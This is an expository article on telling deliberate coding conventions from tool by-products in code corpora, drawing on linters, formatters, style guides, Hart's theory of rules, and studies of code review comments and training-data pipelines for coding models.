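# Code review comments, linter rules and formatter output: telling deliberate conventions from tool by-products in code corpora

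## Conventions and tool by-products in source code

Source code is full of patterns that the programming language does not require. Python treats `'hello'` and `"hello"` as the same text, and a function runs the same way whether it is called `fetchStatus` or `fetch_status`. Yet in most projects one form dominates. Often this is because people want that form and write it into a guide, set a program to check for it, or ask colleagues to fix code that departs from it. A *convention* is a way of writing code that the language does not require but that a group expects of its members. Other patterns appear because a tool wrote or rearranged the code. Such a pattern is a *by-product regularity* if nobody chose it for its own sake.

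Finished source files rarely show which patterns are deliberate conventions and which are tool by-products. This is a practical problem for people who build or audit a *coding model*, a language model trained to write, complete or review code. A model that treats a by-product as a norm may imitate one tool's quirks in a project that has never used the tool, or flag harmless code as wrong. Missing a real convention can do more harm, because the model may leave out a practice that reviewers insist on for safety if that practice is scarce in the training files. A *coding agent*, a coding model that works through a task by reading files, running commands and editing code, has the same problem, but it can at least look up a project's settings before it writes anything.

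### The tools and the texts

A *linter* checks code against rules and reports violations. Ruff, a Python linter from the company Astral, has a rule against network calls that set no time limit. Astral's *request-without-timeout (S113)* gives the example `requests.get("https://www.example.com/")`, which may hang forever if the server never answers, and corrects it by adding `timeout=10`.

Projects choose their rules in a *lint configuration*. In an example from Astral's Ruff documentation, `select = ["E", "F"]` turns on every rule whose code starts with E or F, and `ignore = ["F401"]` turns off the check for unused imports. Programmers can silence a rule in one place with a *suppression comment*, which makes a linter or formatter ignore a line or block. For example, `# noqa: F401` at the end of a line silences the unused-import check for that line. If a project leaves a setting unspecified,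 the *tool default* applies. According to Astral's list of settings, Ruff counts an indent as four spaces unless the project gives another number.

A *formatter* goes further than a linter by rewriting the code's layout without changing what the code does. Black, a popular formatter for Python, turns `total=add( 1,2 )` into `total = add(1, 2)`. It has few options by design. According to the project's README, people who adopt Black agree to "cede control over minutiae of hand-formatting" and should not bother configuring it.

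A *code generator* writes whole source files from a specification or template. Protocol Buffers, a system for describing structured messages that programs exchange, includes one. A programmer writes `message Foo {}` in `foo.proto` and runs the compiler, which produces a Python file containing a class named `Foo`. Few people read the result. The README for Protocol Buffers in Python describes the main output file as built for fast loading and "not readable at all".

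The remaining evidence comes from people. A *style guide* is a document that states how code in a language, company or project should be written. The best-known one for Python is *PEP 8* (van Rossum, Warsaw and Coghlan, 2001), written for Python's standard library. One of its rules is that function names should be lowercase with underscores between words, a style programmers call snake_case. If a project has its own guide, that guide takes precedence over *PEP 8*.

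A *pull request* is a proposed change to a project, submitted for review before anyone merges it. On the hosting site GitHub, a reviewer finishes a review by choosing to comment, approve or request changes, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. Reviewers can also comment on a single line, and the comment and its replies form a *review thread*. GitHub's *Commenting on a pull request* explains that the person who proposed the change can mark the thread as resolved once the matter is settled.

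*Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) reproduces a typical case from Microsoft. A developer submitted a small, working class with two parameters named `res` and `str` and one very long line. A second developer objected that the names were not descriptive enough and that the line needed wrapping. The version added to the codebase used the names `queryResults` and `queryStrings` and had a shorter line.

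A *code corpus* is a large collection of source files, sometimes with their history and discussion, used for research or training. Allamanis and his co-authors used a corpus of 10,968 open-source projects. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017) later described billions of tokens (words, symbols or other small units of text) of public code and millions of records of changes, bug fixes and reviews. What anyone can learn about conventions from a corpus depends heavily on whether it keeps those records or only the files.

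### Why a common pattern need not be a norm

If 98 percent of the functions in a corpus have snake_case names, then people or their tools regularly use snake_case, but the count does not show that snake_case is a rule. Philosophers of law faced the same problem of distinguishing a rule from a regularity when they tried to say what a rule is. The standard treatment is in the chapter *Sovereign and Subject* of H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961).

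Hart compares a group's habit of going to the cinema on Saturday nights with a rule that men bare their heads in church. Both behaviours are general, so an observer who only recorded them could not tell the habit from the rule. Hart finds three differences. First, nobody need object when someone skips the cinema, whereas a man who keeps his hat on in church commits a fault and is criticised. Second, those who make the criticism and most of those who receive it accept it as justified. Third, a rule requires at least some members to see the behaviour as a standard for the whole group, which Hart calls the *internal aspect* of rules. Chess players, for example, not only move the queen in similar ways but also have views about how everyone ought to move it.

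Hart holds that a group can have a rule even though a minority breaks it and refuses to recognise it. He declines to say how many members must treat the rule as a standard, or how often, just as he wouldn't say how many hairs a man may have and still be bald. The internal aspect of a rule must show in criticism, demands for conformity and words like "ought" and "wrong", but it need not involve a feeling of compulsion. This is convenient for a reader of code corpora, because people leave such words in writing when they review each other's work.

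In software, the counterpart of Hart's criticism is a *sanction*, a response that treats a departure from a pattern as a fault. Examples include a reviewer's request for changes, a linter warning, a failure of the build (the automatic assembly and checking of the program) and a rejected contribution.

Criticism of people who deviate from a practice does not by itself show that the practice is a rule, though. Kaplan (2021), in *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules*, restates the theory as two conditions, that enough people behave in a certain way and that enough of them treat the behaviour as a standard. He then discusses a counterexample from the philosopher G. J. Warnock. Baseball fielders regularly move closer to home plate when a weak batter is up, and spectators think badly of a fielder who doesn't. Yet it seems odd to call this a rule, like the rule that a batter is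 out after three strikes, because moving in is just good play. Most philosophers who discuss the example think it refutes Hart's theory. Kaplan disagrees, and notes that two earlier defenders of the theory argued that fielders are following an unspoken rule, which looks slight only in comparison with the game's written rules.

The baseball example carries over to code review, whoever is right about baseball. Suppose a reviewer asks a colleague to change code that reads the same large file twice, because it makes the program slow. The colleague may well accept this criticism, but it would be just as sensible in a project with no shared practice about files. So the reason a reviewer gives matters, as well as the objection.

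### Laws and mores

Allamanis and his co-authors define a coding convention as a syntactic restriction that the language's grammar does not impose. They divide conventions into "laws", which people state explicitly and enforce, and "mores", which are unspoken common practices that emerge from many separate decisions. Mores are hard to write down as a fixed set of rules, so a rule-based formatter cannot enforce them, and even programmers who work on the code every day have trouble following them all.

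The division is useful, but Hart's question becomes pressing for mores. A common practice that nobody talks about might be a standard that everyone would defend if it were threatened. It might equally be a habit or a by-product of a tool. Taken literally, "a restriction that the grammar does not impose" would cover all three. The definition of a convention given earlier is narrower in that it requires a group to expect the pattern of its members. It is also broader, because it covers choices that affect how a program behaves, such as setting a time limit on a network call, as well as names and layout.

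Naturalize, a tool by Allamanis and colleagues, learns a project's style from its files and suggests changes where naming or layout is surprising compared with the rest. They describe it as "descriptive, not prescriptive". The developers of JUnit, a Java testing framework, rejected its suggestion to rename a variable from `e` to `t` because the project's convention was to use `e`. The suggestion accurately reflected the existing code, but the places that led to it violated that convention. After the researchers pointed out those places, the developers changed them to match the convention.

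### What next-token training leaves out

A language model learns to predict text one token at a time. The simplest kind, which Naturalize uses in a refined form, looks at a fixed number of preceding tokens (the context) and estimates the probability of the next token from counts:

P(token | context) = (times the token follows the context) / (times the context occurs)

In each of two invented corpora, a string follows `print(` 1,000 times, and 950 of those strings open with a double quote. In the first, the developers argued about quotes for a month, settled on double, and have corrected one another ever since. In the second, a formatter changed the quotes and nobody noticed. The estimated probability that such a string opens with a double quote is 0.95 in both corpora, because the formula doesn't account for how the quotes got there. The estimate reflects what Kaplan, following Hart, calls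 the external point of view. From that point of view, skipping across the street and crossing away from the crosswalk are both merely unusual. Many people would add that the second is forbidden, but the estimate doesn't capture that judgement.

Modern coding models replace the table of counts with a neural network and take in far more context, but this stage of their training still consists of predicting the next token. The longer context helps when it contains evidence of what caused a pattern. If a formatter's configuration file sits beside the code in the training text, for example, a model can learn that the file and a certain layout go together, without necessarily learning that the formatter produced the layout. Later stages of training, in which people or automatic tests score a model's output, can supply approval and disapproval directly, but only for the patterns the scoring covers.

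Evidence of sanctions is especially easy to lose. When a reviewer objects to a line and the author fixes it, the merged file contains the fixed line and no sign of the objection. Allamanis and his co-authors suspect that programmers correct many violations before anyone else sees the code, and those corrections leave no public record. In the files, a strictly enforced convention can therefore look the same as a pattern that no one has ever questioned.

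### An example project

Consider an invented Python project called `parceltrack`, which asks delivery companies' servers where a parcel is. Its developers run Black on every change, use Ruff with a short list of rules, and point newcomers to PEP 8. A typical function looks like this:

```python
import requests

from parceltrack import shipment_pb2


def fetch_shipment(tracking_id):
    response = requests.get(
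        "https://api.example.com/v1/status", params={"id": tracking_id}, timeout=10
    )
    return shipment_pb2.Shipment.FromString(response.content)
```

Five regularities run through the repository, and in the finished files each holds almost without exception.

Strings have double quotes. Van Rossum and colleagues recommend neither single nor double quotes for ordinary strings, and tell projects to pick a rule and stick to it.

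Lines wrap at 88 characters. The project's configuration sets no line length, and 88 is the default in Black. According to its documentation, this limit is 10 percent over 80 and produces noticeably shorter files than 80 or 79 would. PEP 8 sets a limit of 79, or up to 99 if a team agrees. The longest line in the function above has 83 characters, which is within Black's limit but over PEP 8's basic one.

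Function names are in snake_case, as PEP 8 asks.

Python modules that hold Protocol Buffers message definitions have names ending in `_pb2.py`. Developers write a file such as `shipment.proto`, and the compiler generates `shipment_pb2.py` from it. According to the *Python Generated Code Guide*, version 2 of Protocol Buffers had a completely different interface from version 1, and Python has no compile-time type checking to catch a mix-up, so the designers put the version number in the file name where programmers would see it. Newer versions of the message language have kept the same ending.

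Every network call in `parceltrack` sets an explicit timeout. Whenever a pull request leaves one out, reviewers ask for it and the author adds it. No document in the project mentions the practice, and Ruff's rule for missing timeouts is not enabled.

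## Finding conventions in code review comments

Only the review threads of `parceltrack` show that its timeouts are a convention, so an auditor has to find threads where a reviewer objected to a missing timeout. These threads are unusually good evidence because they record the objection in ordinary words next to the line that prompted it. But most threads are about something else, and even a firm request may reflect only one reviewer's taste.

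### How much of review concerns conventions

Allamanis and colleagues read 169 code reviews drawn at random from Microsoft's product groups in 2014. The reviews contained 1,093 threads. They counted how many threads and how many reviews included feedback on conventions.

| Subject of the feedback | Share of threads | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Any convention | 18% | 38% |
| Naming | 9% | 24% |
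| Formatting | 2% | 9% |

The columns differ so much because a review counts in the right-hand column if it has even one convention thread, and the average review had six or seven threads in all. The gap would be wider if convention threads didn't cluster in the same reviews. Eighteen percent of the threads is about 197, and 38 percent of the reviews is about 64, so reviews with any feedback on conventions averaged about three such threads. If those threads had been spread at random among reviews of equal length, about 72 percent of reviews would have had at least one. The thread figure is the one needed to estimate how much material a corpus will yield, while the review figure is better for judging how often a team's members encounter such feedback.

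Because the sample had only 169 reviews, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 38 percent is wide, from 31 to 46 percent. The researchers also read 1,000 commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to saved changes) from eight open-source projects. Only 4 percent mentioned a change made to follow a convention, though programmers also make such changes without mentioning them.

Later researchers have drawn the boundary differently. In *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews*, Oliveira, Santos and colleagues (2024) classified 2,401 comments on lines of code in 363 open-source Java projects. They judged 1,012 of them (42 percent) to be about making code easier to understand, including by adding missing documentation or simplifying needlessly complicated logic. In a sample of 385 of these comments that they examined more closely, 78 were about identifiers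 and 42 about formatting. Extrapolated to all 2,401 comments, that is roughly 9 percent for naming, the same as at Microsoft, and 5 percent for formatting.

In *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?* (2025), Bouraffa, Pham and Maalej examined a GitHub feature that lets reviewers write the replacement code. Of 1,775 suggestions, 304 (17 percent) concerned code style. The similarity to Microsoft's 18 percent may be a coincidence, because the researchers found no consistent definition of style across projects and had to adopt one. They also counted only suggestions that came with an explanation and that both annotators had labelled the same way.

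### From threads to candidate conventions

The first step is to collect threads from every closed pull request, including those the project turned down, since rejecting a contribution is a sanction. Each comment should come with its replies, its date, the line it refers to and the version of the code the reviewer saw. GitHub also stores a state for each review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of automated reviewers, lists four: commented, approved, changes requested and dismissed. The state applies to the whole review, so a comment in a "changes requested" review is not necessarily a demand.

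The next step is to separate bot comments from human ones. An account's type helps, but its name needs checking too. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark built from human review comments, searches for names ending in "[bot]" and also uses a list of 19 known AI reviewers. The search alone would miss `coderabbitai`. Oliveira and colleagues discarded bot comments, such as a complaint that a 59-line method exceeded a 30-line limit, because no human reviewer had judged the case.

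It is better to set automated comments aside than to delete them, because people sometimes endorse them. At Google, these comments carry a "Please fix" button. According to Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*, a reviewer who clicks it posts a new comment requiring the author to address the issue before merging.

Many of the remaining comments do not request a change. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2025) used a language model to label the 176,613 comments in the largest public review dataset. The model classed 62.6 percent as prescribing an action, 24.6 percent as seeking or giving an explanation, and 12.8 percent as describing the code without asking for anything. A comment's grammar is a poor guide to whether it requests a change. Oliveira and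 colleagues treated "Why protected?" as a real question, but "wrong indent?" as a request to fix the indentation.

Very short comments also need care. *LAURA* (2025), a system that generates review comments, excludes human comments of one or two words from its data as low-value. This filter removes "ditto", which means little on its own but shows that the reviewer has just applied the same standard a second time. An auditor should attach each "ditto" to the comment it repeats.

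A reviewer's reason, if given, helps to distinguish a convention from ordinary good sense. "We always set a timeout here" appeals to a shared practice, and so does a link to the project's guide. Most reviewers don't explain themselves so clearly. Only 50 of the 385 comments in Oliveira and colleagues' sample explicitly said that the aim was to make the code easier to understand, and the researchers could not classify remarks like "better to use putString", which could equally have been about speed.

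Using a model to clean up the comments at this stage is risky. Ben Sghaier and colleagues told a model to make comments clearer and more polite while keeping their meaning, and the share labelled prescriptive rose to 90.2 percent. Part of the rise may come from how the labels were counted. The original shares add up to 100 percent, but the later ones add up to about 118 because one comment can have several labels. As a share of all labels, the later figure would be about 77 percent, which is still a rise. If "is this needed?" becomes "remove this" in the corpus, reviewers will seem more demanding than they were.

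The next check is whether the code changed after the comment. LAURA uses a "10-line rule", which assumes that a change within ten lines of a comment probably addresses it. Results from Google suggest how far an automatic check can overstate the share of comments that were resolved. Vijayvergiya and colleagues studied 6,000 files on which AutoCommenter, their automated reviewer, had commented. In half of them, the comment no longer applied to the merged version. They inspected 40 of those cases by hand and found that the author's change had directly resolved the issue in 80 percent, so they estimated the true resolution rate at about 40 percent.

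Oliveira and colleagues checked by hand from the start. Code authors made the requested change in 323 of the 385 threads about understandability (84 percent), against 254 of 385 threads about other things (66 percent). In eight threads the code author claimed to have made the change, but the researchers could not find it. Developers later permanently reversed only two of the 314 merged fixes. A lasting fix is some sign that people accept the criticism, as Hart's account of rules requires, though a code author may also comply just to get the work merged.

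Comments with the same request then go into one group, whatever their wording. Counting the reviewers, authors and pull requests in each group, as well as the comments, helps separate conventions from personal preferences. If one reviewer asks for timeouts thirty times and nobody else does, the requests may reflect that reviewer's care rather than a project convention. Grouping is easier at Google, where reviewers often end a comment with a link to the relevant page of guidance, because comments with the same link belong in the same group.

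Suppose the search in `parceltrack` finds eleven threads about missing timeouts, in which four reviewers corrected nine authors. Setting a timeout is then a strong candidate for a convention. In a twelfth thread, the author replies that the call goes to a test server on the same machine, and the reviewer agrees to leave it. This reply is as valuable as the eleven corrections because it shows where the convention stops. Bouraffa and colleagues describe a real case in which a reviewer changed `addrKnown` to `m_addr_known` and noted that *new* members of a class should use the new style. A count of names in that project would find two competing patterns, but the comment shows that the project is phasing one of them out.

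In 25 of the threads that Oliveira and colleagues studied, the author rejected the suggestion and defended the original code. In one project, a reviewer asked for an `if` statement to become a one-line conditional expression to make it more readable, and in another project a reviewer asked for the reverse. The two requests look like noise when pooled, but each may be a valid convention in its own project, so grouping should start within a project.

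Conventions can also change over time, and reviewers may apply them less strictly to older code. AutoCommenter learned from old comments about Python imports and drew a burst of complaints because Google had changed the practice in early 2022. It also commented on new configuration flags in shared libraries, which the guidance discourages but reviewers accept in older code.

Review threads provide little evidence about code that nobody commented on. According to Vijayvergiya and colleagues, a reviewer may pass over a violation because they don't know the practice, are looking only at the changed lines, or have mentioned the problem once and expect the author to fix it throughout. A lack of comments is even harder to interpret when a formatter has already tidied the code.

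### Measuring conformance without reading the comments

There is a cheaper way to study what review does to code, which is to compare the code before and after and ignore the discussion. In *Does Code Review Promote Conformance?* (2021), Sri-iesaranusorn, Kula and Ishio did this for 27,736 reviewed patches from OpenStack, a large open-source project for running cloud computers. They used language models of the simple counting kind to measure how closely a patch resembled earlier ones. The measure is cross-entropy, the average surprise per token:

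H = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(token | preceding tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens in the patch, and a low H means that the patch consists largely of sequences common in the model's training data. Patches had lower cross-entropy after review than when first submitted, most clearly in Python. Accepted patches also had lower cross-entropy than abandoned ones.

Both review and acceptance are associated with greater similarity to earlier code, as one would expect if reviewers enforce conventions. But a patch could also become more similar between versions because its author reused an existing helper function or ran a formatter. The measure can help an auditor choose which patches to read, but it doesn't show which changes anyone requested.

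### What linters leave to reviewers

An auditor needs to read the review threads as well as the lint configuration, because linters can't detect everything that reviewers ask for. Oliveira and colleagues compared the 323 problems that code authors had fixed with the 1,315 rules of four Java linters. At least one linter could detect 89 of the problems, or 28 percent. Linters could detect 25 of the 37 formatting problems, but only 7 of the 71 bad identifiers and none of the 26 problems with the wording of messages. A linter can detect that a parameter starts with a capital letter, but it can't easily tell that `getDates` would be clearer as `getDateRange`.

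The 89 includes problems that a linter would catch only with the right settings, whether or not the project used those settings. On the other hand, some of the projects may have run linters that caught problems before review, so reviewers would have had no reason to mention them. The sample would then over-represent the problems that linters miss.

Evidence from Google supports this. AutoCommenter was trained on human comments that linked to a page of guidance, and for each new file it predicts where a violation is and which page applies. Three of its developers, all experienced in building analysis tools, took the 50 pages it cited most often and asked whether a linter could check each practice. They judged that 33 were beyond traditional static analysis, which examines code by fixed rules without running it, though they initially disagreed on about 15 percent of the pages. Google had already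 written down all 50 practices, so the figure leaves out unwritten conventions like the one about timeouts.

### Kleene: turning threads into rules

Several companies now use language models to turn old review threads into written rules for automated reviewers. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues built and run one such system, Kleene, at GA technologies, a Japanese real-estate technology company. Their 2026 paper, *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, follows 65 days of its use and is a good test of how much of a reviewer's point remains when a comment becomes a rule.

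Kleene's pipeline started from 3,579 human threads on merged pull requests. Language models first screened out threads of little general value. In the next step, which the researchers call a reproduction gate, a model reviewed the original change with the human comment hidden, in up to three attempts. If it made the same point, the pipeline was designed to drop the thread, since the model needed no rule. Otherwise, a model drafted a rule and revised it until an automated reviewer given the rule could catch both the original problem and an invented second example. This loop did not check whether the reviewer would also flag code the rule did not cover.

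The gate makes sense for Kleene, but it would distort a survey of conventions because it removes those that a model has already learned. It might well remove the timeout convention in `parceltrack` for that reason.

The researchers then compared rules with their source threads. They chose 12 rules that had produced both a request for change and a comment that Kleene withheld, and identified 56 clauses that Kleene had later given as a reason for a comment. Only 2 were explicit in a source thread. Another 38 added conditions or steps to something a reviewer had written, and the researchers found no source passage for the other 16.

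In one case, a reviewer suggested setting a minimum and maximum number of items in a list. The resulting rule included this suggestion, along with a new rationale about loops and external calls whose workload grows with the length of the list. Two months later, Kleene cited that rationale against code that sent an error notification inside a loop. The advice may have been good, and the developer's code did change, but the original reviewer had said nothing about loops or external calls.

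So the text of an extracted rule is weak evidence of what a group expects. The figures are limited because the 12 rules are not a random sample, and a model divided them into clauses and did the coding. One of the researchers checked the coding rule by rule and supported it for 11 of the 12. A missing passage also doesn't prove that the reviewer held no such view.

Kleene's usage records are just as easy to misread. During the study, 464 rules had at least one chance to be useful, meaning that the automated reviewer that reads them ran in their repository.

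| Count | What it can show about a norm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 464 rules deployed | Somebody once raised a related point in review (traceable for 410 of them) | Whether anyone else expects it |
| 259 rules named | Kleene gave the rule as the basis of at least one draft comment | Whether the rule really applied, and whether the comment asked for anything |
| 195 rules led to a comment shown | Kleene did not withhold the comment | Whether the developer read it or agreed |
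| 94 rules led to a recorded code change | The record links a change to the comment | Who made the change, and why |

The 205 rules that Kleene never named may still be in use. If Kleene's comments had fallen evenly on the rules in each repository, chance alone would have left about 130 unnamed. Reviewers also have no reason to comment on a convention that everybody follows. If for 65 days all the developers of `parceltrack` remembered to set timeouts, a rule about timeouts would score zero.

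A comment that names a rule is also weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers read 79 further comments that named the 12 rules, and 45 requested no change. In 27 of those 45, Kleene said that the rule applied but that the work could wait or that the code already met the rule's purpose.

Even for the 94 rules with a code change, the changes don't show that anyone was sanctioned for breaking the rule. For 17 of these rules, the only recorded changes came from sessions in which Kleene made repairs automatically. In the other sessions, developers ran Kleene on their own work before opening a pull request, so no colleague had objected to anything.

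The researchers also tested whether extracting rules from threads improved reviews. They built 20 test changes around five rules and gave a reviewing model the original thread, the extracted rule or neither. Ten of the changes contained a problem to report. The model found 3 with neither, 8 with the thread and 10 with the rule, but the test is too small for the difference between 8 and 10 to mean much. One thread was a single sentence asking a colleague to write out the word "opportunity", and with it the model flagged a parameter called `bk` that it otherwise missed. The rule may have helped more than the thread with exceptions. In five cases where an exception written into the rule applied, the model wrongly requested a change 4 times with the thread and twice with the rule, though this difference could also be chance. It makes sense for an auditor to keep the thread attached to any rule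 drawn from it.

### What reaches a training corpus

Model builders collect far more review threads and read much less of what they collect. The data processing for StarCoder2, a family of open coding models, is a well-documented historical case. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two relevant collections, one of source files and one of pull requests.

The collection's source files come only from the latest revision of each repository's main branch, so the collection has the corrected lines but not the earlier versions or the objections to them.

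The pull-request collection could in principle restore all this. It began with about 300 million pull requests and ended with 3.3 million. The main steps each removed a different kind of evidence:

- The researchers dropped pull requests that bots had opened and those with comments only from bots, and removed bot comments from the rest. This cleared away a great deal of noise, but also automated complaints that authors had acted on.
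- They dropped pull requests that nobody had approved or merged. Rejections went with them, including any in which a contributor refused to follow a convention and the project said no.
- They removed comments of under 20 characters, but made an exception for review comments on code. "Use snake_case" on a line of code therefore survived, while "We don't do this" in the general discussion did not.
- If the excerpt of code attached to a review comment was longer than 10,000 characters, they kept the comment and the file name but discarded the excerpt. A reader can then see that someone objected, but not to what.
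- They anonymised usernames. This protects people's privacy, but makes it hard to tell whether a repeated request came from one reviewer or from many.
- They thinned out busy repositories to make the collection more varied, keeping only 100 pull requests from any repository with more than 1,000. In a project with 5,000, a request that reviewers had made in 50 of them would survive about once.

The last step may do the most harm to the evidence for conventions, because repetition within a project distinguishes a shared expectation from a passing remark. It's a reasonable choice for training a general model, where variety is more useful than repeated reminders about timeouts.

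*Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) describes Clean-PR, a newer pipeline that keeps much of this design. It turns each pull request into search-and-replace edits for a model to learn, and it filters out bot activity and short comments, again with an exception for review comments. Reviewers' comments are an optional part of each example. If the edits lead straight from the old code to the merged code, they skip the version that the reviewer objected to. For example, if an author left out a timeout in the first draft and added it in the second, the omission would appear in neither the starting code nor the edits, and only the comment would show it.

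Takizawa's *Code Review Dataset* (2026) preserves that middle stage. It has more than 167,000 examples from 725 repositories, each with a human reviewer's comment and about 50 lines of code from before and after the author's response. This makes it much better suited to finding corrections. But Takizawa kept only comments from merged pull requests where the nearby code later changed, and left out replies, so authors who successfully argued for an exception are missing. The dataset also has more than 51,000 pieces of code from files that drew no comment, labelled "No issues found." For the reasons that Vijayvergiya and colleagues give, some of those pieces probably break conventions that the reviewer overlooked or chose not to mention, and a model trained on them would learn to accept the violations. Each row gives the repository and pull request number, so an auditor can read the rest of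 the conversation on GitHub.

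## Reading style guides and linter configurations

Nobody at `parceltrack` wrote down the rule about timeouts, but most projects put some of their expectations in writing, in a style guide or a lint configuration. A written rule saves an auditor the work of grouping comments, but it doesn't show how firmly anyone holds to it. Guides contain rules that nobody enforces, and configurations contain lines copied from other projects.

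### Grading a written rule

An auditor can grade a rule by its wording, scope, exceptions and enforcement. "Must" usually marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation that a good reason can override, and "may" a permission. But style guides rarely keep to these three words. In PEP 8, van Rossum and colleagues capitalize MUST and SHOULD in a sentence about names in the standard library, but most of their rules are plain instructions such as "Use 4 spaces per indentation level."

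| Subject in PEP 8 | Wording | Scope | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII characters in names | "MUST" | Standard library | Requirement |
| English words in names | "SHOULD", wherever feasible | Standard library | Recommendation with an exception |
| Lines of at most 79 characters | "Limit all lines" | Strict in the standard library, adjustable elsewhere | Depends on the project |
| Line breaks around operators | Either place "permissible", one "suggested" for new code | Python code in general | Permission with a mild preference |
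| Single or double quotes | "Pick a rule and stick to it" | Each project | Consistency required, form left open |

The 79-character line limit lets programmers keep several files open side by side in narrow windows. Teams that agree on a longer limit should still wrap comments and docstrings (descriptions placed inside the code) at 72 characters. Nothing in `parceltrack` records an agreement on its 88-character limit.

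For decades, the recommended style was to break a long formula after an operator such as `+`. PEP 8 now suggests breaking before the operator, so that it sits next to the value it applies to. If a corpus contains both forms, the difference may therefore reflect when the code was written.

PEP 8 recommends neither single nor double quotes for ordinary strings. However, triple-quoted strings should always have double quotes, and a string that contains one kind of quote should have the other kind around it. PEP 8 could explain the double quotes around a docstring in `parceltrack`, but not those around `"id"`.

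All these rules come with a general warning. A section headed "A Foolish Consistency is the Hobgoblin of Little Minds" was already in the first version, van Rossum and Warsaw's *Style Guide for Python Code* (2001). In the current text, consistency with the guide matters less than consistency within a project, which matters less than consistency within one module or function. Programmers should never break compatibility with existing code just to comply. They may also ignore a guideline if:

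- following it would make the code harder to read;
- the surrounding code breaks it too;
- the code is older than the guideline and nobody has another reason to change it;
- the code must run on old versions of Python that lack the recommended feature.

PEP 8 permits a function in an old file to break its rules to match the surrounding code, so an auditor should not count such a function as evidence against a rule. Code written after the rule appeared, in files with no older style to match, is a fairer test.

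Other projects write their exceptions more loosely. Andlytics, an Android project, asks contributors to aim for lines of at most 100 characters "unless it looks better being on a single line" (quoted in Zou, Xuan and colleagues, 2019, *How does code style inconsistency affect pull request integration?*). With an exception this loose, a reviewer could hardly reject a contribution for exceeding the limit.

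Evidence that a rule is enforced usually lies outside the style guide. One exception is in PEP 8, which advises against spaces at the ends of lines and adds that many projects automatically reject them. Zou and colleagues looked for evidence of enforcement in the outcomes of 50,092 pull requests to 117 Java projects. They took 37 criteria that appear in both Google's and Oracle's Java style guides and checked whether each pull request followed or broke them in the same way as the files it changed. Inconsistent pull requests were slightly less likely to be merged and took slightly longer to close. These small effects don't prove that the projects were lenient, since a contributor who fixes the style when asked can still get the work merged.

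### A lint configuration, line by line

Suppose `parceltrack` also has a small website in JavaScript, and its developers check the code with ESLint, a widely used JavaScript linter. Their configuration is short:

```javascript
import js from "@eslint/js";
import { defineConfig } from "eslint/config";

export default defineConfig([
  js.configs.recommended,
  {
    rules: {
      camelcase: "error",
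      "no-alert": "warn",
      // If saving a preference fails, carry on silently.
      "no-empty": "off",
    },
  },
]);
```

The two `import` lines load ESLint's own material, and the `export` line hands the settings to ESLint. None of them reveals anything about style.

`js.configs.recommended` is an inherited preset, a set of rules that someone else put together. By using it, the developers accepted dozens of rules, including one against unused variables, perhaps without reading the list. Their choice shows that they wanted ESLint's general advice, but it is little evidence of what they thought of any one rule.

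`camelcase: "error"` is much better evidence of a deliberate convention. The preset doesn't include this rule, so somebody chose to require names like `trackingId` instead of `tracking_id`. But the rule also covers object property names by default, and these developers didn't change that option, so that part of the result comes from the tool.

With `"no-alert": "warn"`, ESLint prints a message about pop-up alerts but still finishes successfully. The developers may regard the rule as advice, or they may be introducing it gradually. An error makes ESLint exit with a failure code, which stops the build only if the build runs ESLint and acts on the exit code. Running ESLint with `--max-warnings 0` makes warnings count as failures too. An auditor therefore needs the build instructions as well as the configuration.

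`"no-empty": "off"` cancels a rule from the preset, with a reason in the comment above it. Somebody evidently disagreed with the rule in at least one situation. But the setting is broader than the reason requires. The developers turned off the whole rule, although ESLint has a narrower option that exempts only empty `catch` blocks.

A rule that appears neither in the file nor in the preset is simply inactive. Its absence doesn't mean that the developers dislike it.

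Sometimes a project turns off a linter rule because another tool already does the job. typescript-eslint, which adapts ESLint to TypeScript (JavaScript with added types), gives an example configuration in *What About Formatting?* that ends with `eslint-config-prettier`, a preset that switches off all formatting rules so that a formatter can handle layout. A project that uses this preset may still require semicolons, even though its linter no longer checks for them.

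Developers also misunderstand settings. *Still Manual?* (2026), a study of turning written standards into lint configurations, examined 500 Stack Overflow questions and found 90 about difficulties with this task. Some users had misread what an ESLint option for exceptions did. Running the linter on a few test lines is safer than inferring a rule's effect from its name. ESLint's `--print-config` flag lists the settings that apply to a file after all presets and overrides.

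### How often projects depart from defaults

*Analyzing the State of Static Analysis* (Beller, Bholanath and colleagues, 2016) reports two studies of nine code-checking tools, covering 122 and 168,214 open-source projects. Most configurations differed slightly from the default, and hardly any added new checks. Most never changed after they were introduced, and any changes tended to come within a day. A change made years later is therefore unusual, and the discussion around it is worth finding.

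"Default" can mean different things in the same tool. The code-checking service SonarQube Cloud tests code against a set of conditions called a quality gate. It has a built-in gate, but an organisation can make another gate the default for its projects. *Dealing with SonarQube Cloud* (Nocera, Fucci and Scanniello, 2025) reports that 75 percent of 265 projects used their organisation's default and 55 percent used the built-in gate, so at least 20 percent had a customised gate as their default. A project that never changed its settings may therefore still be under a rule that its organisation chose deliberately.

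Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures for Python in *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study*. Among the 10,000 most-starred Python projects on GitHub, they found 3,094 that configured at least one of five tools, including Ruff, Black and the older linter Flake8. Their figures leave out projects that run a tool without configuring it, and so probably overstate how often users depart from defaults.

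Ruff users mostly enabled whole groups of rules. For example, 64.4 percent enabled the F group. They disabled rules one at a time, most often E501, the line-length limit, which 34.5 percent disabled. Disabling a single rule is a more specific decision than enabling a group, so disabled rules are often better evidence of intention than enabled ones.

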